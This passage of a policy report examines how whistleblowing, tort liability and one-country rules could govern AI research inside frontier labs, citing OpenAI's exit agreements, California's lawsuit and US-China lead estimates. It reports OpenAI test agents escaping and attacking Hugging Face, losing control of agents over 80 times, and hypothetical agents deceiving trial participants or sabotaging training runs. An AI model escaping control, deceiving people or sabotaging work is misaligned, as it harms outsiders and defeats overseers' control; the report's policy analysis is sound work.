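The directive is the broadest of the three, and the AI Office can do more with a report than California can. The office can demand documents, evaluate the model and order the provider to reduce a serious risk. But it can only enforce the AI Act, which may not cover a model that a lab uses solely for research. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but would have to rely on American law to keep their job.

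### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2026 firings

Labs have also used contracts to keep staff quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded AI Futures Project, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. Sam Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and released former staff from the promise.

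The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because many of the risks they worried about weren't yet illegal. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the agency.

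SB 53 now forbids contracts that block the reports it protects. A lab may still ask departing staff not to criticise it in public.

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, says he was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests above safety (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026) and said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to speak up. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (*OpenAI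 defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, CBS News, 2026).

Charlie Bullock of LawAI knew of no law that would protect such a disclosure and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Outsiders can't judge the dispute without knowing what the three shared. Staff are still in an odd position, because OpenAI invites outside evaluators in and also decides what its employees may tell them.

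Some insiders speak only after they leave. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Former employees can describe a company's culture, but they can't see what its agents are currently doing.

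### The federal whistleblower bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would close much of the gap in protection for people who report legal but dangerous conduct. It would protect anyone who reports a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art model.

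The bill covers contractors and former staff, and lets them report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or someone with authority in the company. A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and twice the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's couldn't override them.

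Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have backed it. But according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, by June 2026 the bill had only been referred to a committee. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. The whistleblower bill expires in January 2027 unless Congress passes the protections, either in that bill or through the amendment.

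The bill would help the engineer in the example, though perhaps not enough. "Substantial and specific" is an established standard that doesn't require a catastrophe, but a lab could argue that faster research is too general a danger to qualify. The bill also gives no agency new power to act on what it learns. The bill would work much better alongside a statute that set the waiting period, because the engineer could then report a plain violation.

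### What other industries show

Companies and regulators have decades of experience with tips about fraud. Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 cases in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey, more than three times as many as internal audits, the next most common source. Just over half of the tips came from employees. However, most of these cases involved people stealing from an employer who wanted to know about it.

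A closer comparison is fraud committed by the company itself. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases exposed by someone outside or below management, employees revealed 17%, more than the media (13%) or the SEC (7%). In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but this is good evidence that rewards help.

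The SEC has paid rewards to whistleblowers since 2011, at 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people. In the financial year ending that month, it received nearly 25,000 tips, over 14,000 of them from just two people. It made awards to 47 people that year. An AI agency with a reward programme would need staff who could find the few valuable reports among thousands.

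Whistleblowers often suffer for speaking up. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Legal protection doesn't reliably prevent this. The law professor Richard Moberly found that only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the first stage in the first three years of cases under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The AI bill would use the same basic complaint procedure, although letting whistleblowers take their cases to a jury should help.

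### How many people have to know

If *n* people see a breach and each has a chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of *n* witnesses independently reports with probability *p*, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% chance per witness, 50 witnesses give a 64% chance of at least one report, while five give only about 10%. For five witnesses to give a 64% chance, each would have to be about nine times as likely to report, at 18%.

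The formula assumes that witnesses decide independently, which they rarely do. They work for the same managers and have heard the same stories about colleagues who complained. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab has frightened all its staff into silence, and that otherwise each witness has a 4% chance of reporting. Each witness's average chance of reporting is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 50 witnesses reports falls to about 44%. People may also stay quiet because they expect someone else to speak.

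Dividing the work into compartments reduces both numbers. One team may see training data arrive and another may see the new model running, while only a few managers know that the model wrote the data. Members of either team could give only weak evidence of a breach.

Automation has a similar effect. A project that once took 50 engineers might need five people directing agents, and the agents won't report violations to the Attorney General's hotline. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research, so the number of human witnesses to a typical project has probably begun to fall. Whistleblowing will therefore be least reliable when research is most automated, which is when the rules matter most.

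### Whether interviews could replace inspectors

AI Futures Project suggests that staff interviews, together with whistleblower protection and harsh penalties, might be enough to verify how a lab divides its computing power, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the lab.

Harsh penalties can make up for a low chance of detection, within limits. Suppose breaking a rule is worth $1 billion to a lab, and every report leads to a fine. With 50 witnesses, a fine of about $1.6 billion would cancel the expected gain. With five, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, and a court might hesitate to impose that based on one engineer's testimony.

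Interviews help because many people who would never volunteer a report won't lie to an investigator, especially since knowingly making a false statement to a federal official is a crime. Suppose a witness's chance of telling the truth rises to 20% under direct questioning. If inspectors interview 100 of a lab's 2,000 researchers at random, they have about a 39% chance of uncovering a breach that 50 people know about, but only a 5% chance if five people know. If the lab's records show which five people had access to the model, questioning all five raises the chance to 67%.

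The suggestion is therefore plausible for large breaches. A lab that was supposed to use 70% of its chips for customers but used only 40% would have to involve its capacity planners, and its sales staff would notice the shortage. Interviews are a poor check on a small team that starts using a new model three weeks early, unless inspectors also have the logs.

### Mistakes, secrets and shares

An honest engineer can be wrong, since the agents in the example might really have been testing safety, or an auditor might have approved an exception that nobody mentioned to the cluster team. SB 53 lets such an engineer use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI adds that companies can probably identify who sent an anonymous report, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

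Reports can also leak secrets, and an employee could pass methods to a rival while pretending to blow the whistle. This is a good reason to protect reports to a secure government office more strongly than public disclosures. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend such protected channels for risks to public safety or national security.

Requiring the lab to keep logs for inspectors would reduce both problems. The engineer would only need to tell the agency which cluster and dates to examine. An inspector could then read the records at the lab and either confirm the breach or clear the lab without taking any code away. The lab would need to store the logs where its managers couldn't alter them after a tip.

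The financial obstacle is harder to remove. Many researchers hold shares worth millions, and a report that slows their employer could reduce the value of those shares even if nobody retaliates. The SEC's reward scale of 10 to 30% of the penalty would yield at most $300,000 from SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. A $2 million reward at the top rate would require a fine of almost $7 million. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day could reach that in a week, but the bill has no reward programme. Rewards may also tempt people to delay reporting a breach until it has grown and would bring a larger fine. The SEC discourages this by cutting awards to people who delay unreasonably.

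### How enforceable rules become with insiders

Lab staff can see breaches that no satellite image or customs record would reveal, sometimes before the lab has benefited from them. Regulators can't measure how willing staff are to report a breach, though they can count the people with access to a model. A whistleblower can't withhold anything from the lab, so a report's value depends on whether another law lets an official stop the work.

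Relying on whistleblowers is a cheap way for a small agency to enforce rules, because there are only a few frontier labs and their own staff do the monitoring. A lab can weaken this enforcement within weeks by moving sensitive work to a small, loyal team, or by rewriting its safety framework and publishing a justification, so that conduct an engineer might have reported no longer breaks any rule.

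## Why liability barely reaches research inside labs

Tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, can apply to dangerous research that breaks no specific rule, because a judge or jury may find a company careless even if no legislature foresaw what it did. A lab that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and no official has to approve its work in advance. But a tort claim normally requires an injury, and research that merely goes too fast injures nobody at the time.

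### The parts of a negligence claim

Most claims against a lab would be for negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the lab owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage.

Suppose a lab lets its agents redesign its training methods with little human review, because this doubles the pace of its research. Two years and three model generations later, one of its models shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the lab over the original decision to hurry.

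Duty is the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish. People generally owe reasonable care to anyone they could foreseeably injure, and labs have warned for years that AI might attack computer networks. Duty would be harder to establish for a plaintiff who has only lost income. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they lost because of a gas leak that hadn't injured them or their property. A firm that failed because AI advanced too quickly for it to adapt would probably lose its case too.

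Breach is harder to prove, because courts usually examine how carefully someone did something, not whether they should have done it. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, compares this to a car accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. The hospital could therefore win by showing that the lab skipped a standard test, but would struggle to show that the lab shouldn't have automated its research. Courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. That reasoning is harder to apply to the pace of AI research, because radios were a cheap and proven precaution and nobody knows what pace of research is safe.

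To prove causation, the hospital must show that the attack probably wouldn't have happened without the lab's decision to hurry. If that decision raised the chance of such an attack from 1% to 1.5%, it accounts for only a third of the risk (0.5 ÷ 1.5), so the attack would probably have happened anyway. The hospital would have to show that the decision more than doubled the risk. The lab could also argue that a competitor would soon have found the same methods.

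Courts also reject claims when the link between conduct and harm is too indirect. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out something dangerous. Nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for that. One lab's faster research can likewise pressure its rivals to rush.

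Finally, the hospital has no claim until it suffers damage. Someone who learns that a lab is running a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster can't sue for a thousandth of the loss in advance. There are narrow exceptions. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill, but they had already drunk well water containing toxic chemicals.

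### Why a firm would skip a worthwhile precaution

Damages lose their deterrent effect when the harm is greater than the company can pay. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion does research with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would prevent $10 billion in expected harm, but the lab can lose no more than its $500 billion value, so its expected liability is at most $500 million. Damages alone therefore give it no financial reason to spend the $2 billion.

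| | Society | The lab |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | At most $500 billion |
| Expected loss at a 0.1% chance | $10 billion | At most $0.5 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Net effect of taking it | Gain of $8 billion | Loss of at least $1.5 billion |

A lab that considers only its own finances would skip the precaution. Skipping it would be negligent under the test Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), because the precaution costs less than the expected harm. Even so, the victims could never collect most of what the lab owed them.

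The precaution would pay for itself only if the lab were worth more than $2 trillion. If the victims had a one-in-five chance of proving causation, the lab would have to be worth more than $10 trillion. Executives would also suffer in a catastrophe, and that may influence them more than the company's balance sheet, but that incentive would exist without tort law.

### Proposed repairs

Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care. Courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil wants it to cover the training and deployment of frontier models. A lab would pay for harm it caused even if it had followed every known safety practice, so it would have a reason to invent better ones.

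Critics worry that strict liability would discourage worthwhile research. A project might be worth $3 billion to society, of which the lab keeps $0.5 billion, and have an expected harm of $1 billion. Society should want the project, but a lab that had to pay for all the harm would abandon it. Weil would answer with subsidies for the benefits. For internal research, a more serious objection is that strict liability removes only one obstacle. The hospital would still have to trace the attack to a decision made two years earlier, and the lab still couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

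Weil's main proposal addresses the limit on what a company can pay. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a small accident showed that the developer had risked a far larger one. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages.

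The $2 billion is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. At nine to one, the punitive damages would be $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion. A decade earlier, in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, the Court had upheld a ratio of 526 to one, partly because the wrongdoing could have caused much greater losses, so Weil's idea has some support. But courts usually also require malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove either in an AI case.

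The method also needs enough near misses. In the example of the $500 billion lab, the possible harm is 20 times what the lab can pay, so near misses would have to be at least 20 times as common as catastrophes. Labs might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large ones less likely. Weil concedes this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. It is the best objection to the proposal, and it applies especially to internal research. If an agent sabotages a training run, it harms only the lab, so no outside victim can sue.

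Compulsory insurance would make a lab pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A lab that couldn't buy a policy, or persuade investors to put up the money instead, couldn't deploy the model. The requirement would affect research only if it applied before the lab used the model internally.

Insurers may be unable to provide that cover. Anthropic warns in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Requiring a policy that nobody sells would in effect ban the work, while requiring only what insurers offer would leave the largest risks uninsured. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 takes the second approach for nuclear power, requiring insurance up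 to a limit and capping liability. Weil considers it a bad model for AI because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

Fines don't require a victim, so a lab that broke a mandatory waiting period would owe the money even if nothing went wrong. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to deter a lab from skipping a $2 billion precaution. That is thousands of times the penalties in state reporting laws.

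But someone must first write the rule and define "AI research" or "a new model" in it. A charge on risk would avoid those definitions, but Weil points out that an action's contribution to AI risk is much harder to estimate than the effect of a ton of carbon dioxide. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right charge for the example lab would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion. A jury setting punitive damages must make a similar estimate, though it can study how the system failed.

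### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's internal testing did harm an outsider, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

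The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses two legal theories that don't require the state to be a victim. The first, public nuisance, covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. The second, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI promised secure and closely monitored testing while it removed safeguards from experimental models and, weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026,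 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged practices. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The defendants are the OpenAI company and its foundation. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000. Penalties for deception could be far larger, because courts may count every misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh.

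No court has ruled on the allegations, and judges disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making companies pay to clean up lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted decades earlier. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. The California precedent could help a state sue over old research decisions, but the lead paint in that case was still in people's houses, where inspectors could find it.

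California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about unsafe testing and misleading promises, although Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The opening of the complaint mentions recursive self-improvement only as a reason to have better safeguards. The state would have a much weaker case against a lab that doubled the speed of its research without letting an agent escape.

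Suits over released chatbots fit tort law better. Florida's June suit over ChatGPT includes claims for negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Cases like these have an injured user and often a saved conversation. OpenAI can still dispute that the conversation caused the injury, but nobody has to trace the injury through several generations of models.

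### What labs tell investors

Labs that sell shares to the public also risk being sued by their investors. When Anthropic filed for its listing in October, 93 of the filing's 335 pages described risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One of these risks is that AI's contribution to the company's own research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

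Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a seriously misleading registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. For later statements, they usually have to prove intent or recklessness. A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had reported no significant change in its risks after discovering a security flaw.

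If a lab tells investors that research might outrun its safeguards when its own staff have concluded that it already has, investors could have a claim before anyone outside the lab gets hurt. If the truth cut the value of a $500 billion company by 10%, shareholders would lose $50 billion, though only those who had bought at the inflated price could sue. Such a suit is a much bigger threat than the fines in state AI laws. But securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, not for taking risks, so a lab that describes its dangerous research accurately can continue it. A frank filing like Anthropic's also makes such a suit harder to win.

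### Asking a judge to stop the work

An injunction can prevent harm even when a company could never pay for a catastrophe. California is seeking one over OpenAI's testing. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, seeking a much broader injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' executives warning about catastrophe. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and they list recursive self-improvement among the practices they call unlawful.

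A state can bring such a case more easily than a private plaintiff can. Since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to show that they lost money or property. Nonprofits can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that they spent resources responding to the practice.

Any plaintiff must also propose an order that a court can enforce. A judge can order a lab to keep its agents off the internet during tests, and an engineer can check whether it has obeyed. An order to do research at a safe speed would be too vague. A law with a fixed waiting period would give judges a clear standard, and the state could seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law against a lab that broke that law.

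### Whether obeying the rules should protect a lab

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI regulation should add to tort law without weakening it. Companies would be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with AI legislation. Amodei also says liability alone is not enough. His proposal would keep ordinary negligence law, so the limits on internal research would have to come from the regulation.

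Supporters of a legal shield think that if a company has done everything an expert agency required, a jury shouldn't be able to decide later that it should have done more. A shield makes costs predictable and gives companies a reason to accept strict oversight. The US Supreme Court has both granted and refused this kind of protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval blocks most state claims about the safety of medical devices that have passed the most thorough review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label didn't protect the manufacturer from a claim that the warning was inadequate.

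In 2024, Anthropic took a position closer to a liability shield. It told California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards and that shortfall contributed materially to the harm. Weil objects that best practices may not be good enough. A shield would be easier to defend if an agency had examined the model as thoroughly as regulators examine a pacemaker. If the shield depended only on complying with current state laws, a lab could qualify by submitting a short summary every quarter.

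### How enforceable liability is

Outsiders can see an accident that affects them, but not a risk that stays inside a lab. Even subpoenas may not reveal much. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Courts can put a dollar value on past harm, but they have no accepted unit for the risk of a future catastrophe.

An award of damages doesn't stop a lab from using a model, though an injunction can. Liability doesn't need a large agency to watch every company, because there are few labs to sue and victims can bring cases themselves.

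A lab could try to evade liability by moving risky research to a subsidiary with few assets, which could be done within weeks, though a court might still make the parent company pay. The lab could also keep developing models while a case is pending. If it finished one every 45 days, it would produce about 24 during a three-year lawsuit.

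## What happens when only one country applies the rules

American fines, court orders and waiting periods apply only to labs that American authorities can reach. The usual objection is that Chinese labs would carry on and take the lead. Whether that happens depends on how far ahead the American labs are, how much Chinese progress relies on American work, and whether companies or researchers would leave the country to escape the rules.

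### How large the American lead is

Researchers usually measure the lead as the time between the leader first reaching a score and the follower reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for models that anyone can download. Most of the best of these are Chinese. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used nine benchmarks, including two that developers couldn't have trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking.

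| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 behind the leading American models | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) behind closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo), same date | 177 days | Raschka |
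| Open-weight models behind closed ones, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, by length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| The same, for hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the best American models at building web pages and other user interfaces, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race reset. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to take over a program through a known flaw, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US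 and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), but a percentage doesn't show how long the gap would take to close.

All these comparisons use released models. Rules on internal use would apply to unreleased ones, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American labs hold their models back for longer than Chinese labs do, the real lead is larger than the one in the table.

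### How much the follower relies on the leader

AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The second figure is longer because Chinese labs get much of their progress from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered, and they would have nothing new to copy once American labs stopped.

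A simple model shows how this works for a partial slowdown. Assume that both countries now advance equally fast. Let *L* be the lead in months, *s* the leader's new speed as a share of its old one, and *c* the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's new work. The follower then advances at (1 − *c*) + *cs*, and the lead lasts for:

*L* ÷ [(1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)] months

A six-month lead that takes a year to close after a complete stop implies that *c* is one half.

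| American speed | Lead lasts, if China copies nothing | Lead lasts, if half of China's progress is copied |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 48 months |

The last column is probably too optimistic. A lab six months behind can keep distilling models already on the market, and it runs out of better models to copy only as it catches up.

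The evidence on *c* is thin. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how labs with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them. It finds that copying methods helps less than one might expect, because the leaders also copy from the followers and each new method still takes months to test and train with. Distillation might cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold. If the saving is threefold and software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, losing distillation would set a follower back by just under six months. That is in line with AI Futures Project's estimate, though both rest on guesses.

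Followers are further behind in hacking than they are overall, which is another hint that distillation helps them keep up. American labs block many hacking requests, so distillers have less to collect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation. But Chinese labs may just have put more effort into other skills.

Automation could increase the lead, because labs with more chips can run more research agents. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter more in the next few years. A limit on research agents would remove part of the advantage, so a strict rule might set American labs back more than the model implies. A mild rule would set them back little. Lifland projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would cause a two-month delay, which is shorter than the lowest estimate of the lead.

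### How security changes the answer

Suppose the American labs are six months ahead and a year away from a model that can do AI research by itself. If they race and spies copy the model a month after training, their lead falls to one month.

If the American labs work at two-thirds speed instead, they finish in 18 months. With *c* at one half, the Chinese labs need 21.6 months to build an equivalent model. The Americans are then about three and a half months ahead, if they have used the extra time to prevent the theft. AI Futures Project argues, without these numbers, that slowing down while improving security could leave a larger lead at the most dangerous stage.

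But eighteen months may not be enough, because the national security programme that Sella Nevo proposes would take two to three years. If security stays weak, going slowly still leaves less to steal, but the Chinese labs get each new model almost as soon as it exists.

Good security would also let American labs slow down while losing less of their lead. If they could prevent all copying, including distillation, the Chinese labs in this model would advance at half their present speed. The American labs could then slow to half speed too and keep their whole lead.

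### Whether labs or researchers would leave

A frontier lab is hard to move because it needs so many chips. If it all came from H100s, the computing power OpenAI had in 2025 would need more than 2 gigawatts of electricity, and few countries have that much to spare. American export rules would also make a move harder. A lab that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose the exception that lets qualifying American companies receive advanced chips there without a licence.

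Companies without big computing clusters can move abroad more easily. Manus, a Chinese-founded company that built AI agents on other firms' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese officials then opened a review of the deal.

An American lab would be more likely to move the restricted work to a foreign office or contractor than to move its headquarters. A law could cover subsidiaries and work done on a lab's behalf abroad, but inspectors would need access to the foreign sites, which the host government could refuse.

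Researchers have little reason to leave the United States for China. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, and those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, according to Epoch AI. Even after adjusting for prices, the American salaries are about twice as high. A waiting period wouldn't change the pay gap, though it might annoy people who want to work with the newest model. The drop in researchers coming to the United States is a bigger concern. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, mostly in the last year. The United States had no pacing law then, so the fall must have other causes.

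### What China requires of its own labs

China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the measures don't cover research agents that a lab uses only internally.

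China's rules on research ethics come closer. Since December 2023, organisations doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas have had to set up an ethics committee. Some projects, including those developing highly autonomous decision systems for uses that affect safety or health, also need an expert review organised by the authorities. An agent that designs training experiments doesn't clearly belong in that category. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, warns about losing control of AI, but it is non-binding guidance.

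None of these documents requires a lab to report how much of its research is done by AI agents, or to wait before using a new model. But Chinese officials can act without published rules. The government can tell researchers not to travel, so it can also tell a lab to slow down, and outsiders might never find out.

### Whether restraint could spread

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

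A country whose rival is rushing has a reason to rush too, since a 50% risk is better than a 60% risk. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which few governments would want even to win. Each country therefore has a reason to do what the other does. The argument fails if one government doesn't believe in the risk, and it is of little use if neither can tell what the other is doing.

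Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China were determined to race, American labs would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei, who opposes a pause, supports coordination with China alongside export controls. AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

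### What the two governments have agreed

Earlier talks achieved little. In Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says future talks should avoid this mismatch.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would share testing methods and warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed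 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not make clear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

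Nothing announced so far limits research. The incident channel could have carried a warning about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a lab doubling the speed of its research doesn't count as an incident. Fist and colleagues recommend using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to check compliance.

### Checking another country's software research

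Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they can't show whether a lab's chips are serving customers or helping to design the next model.

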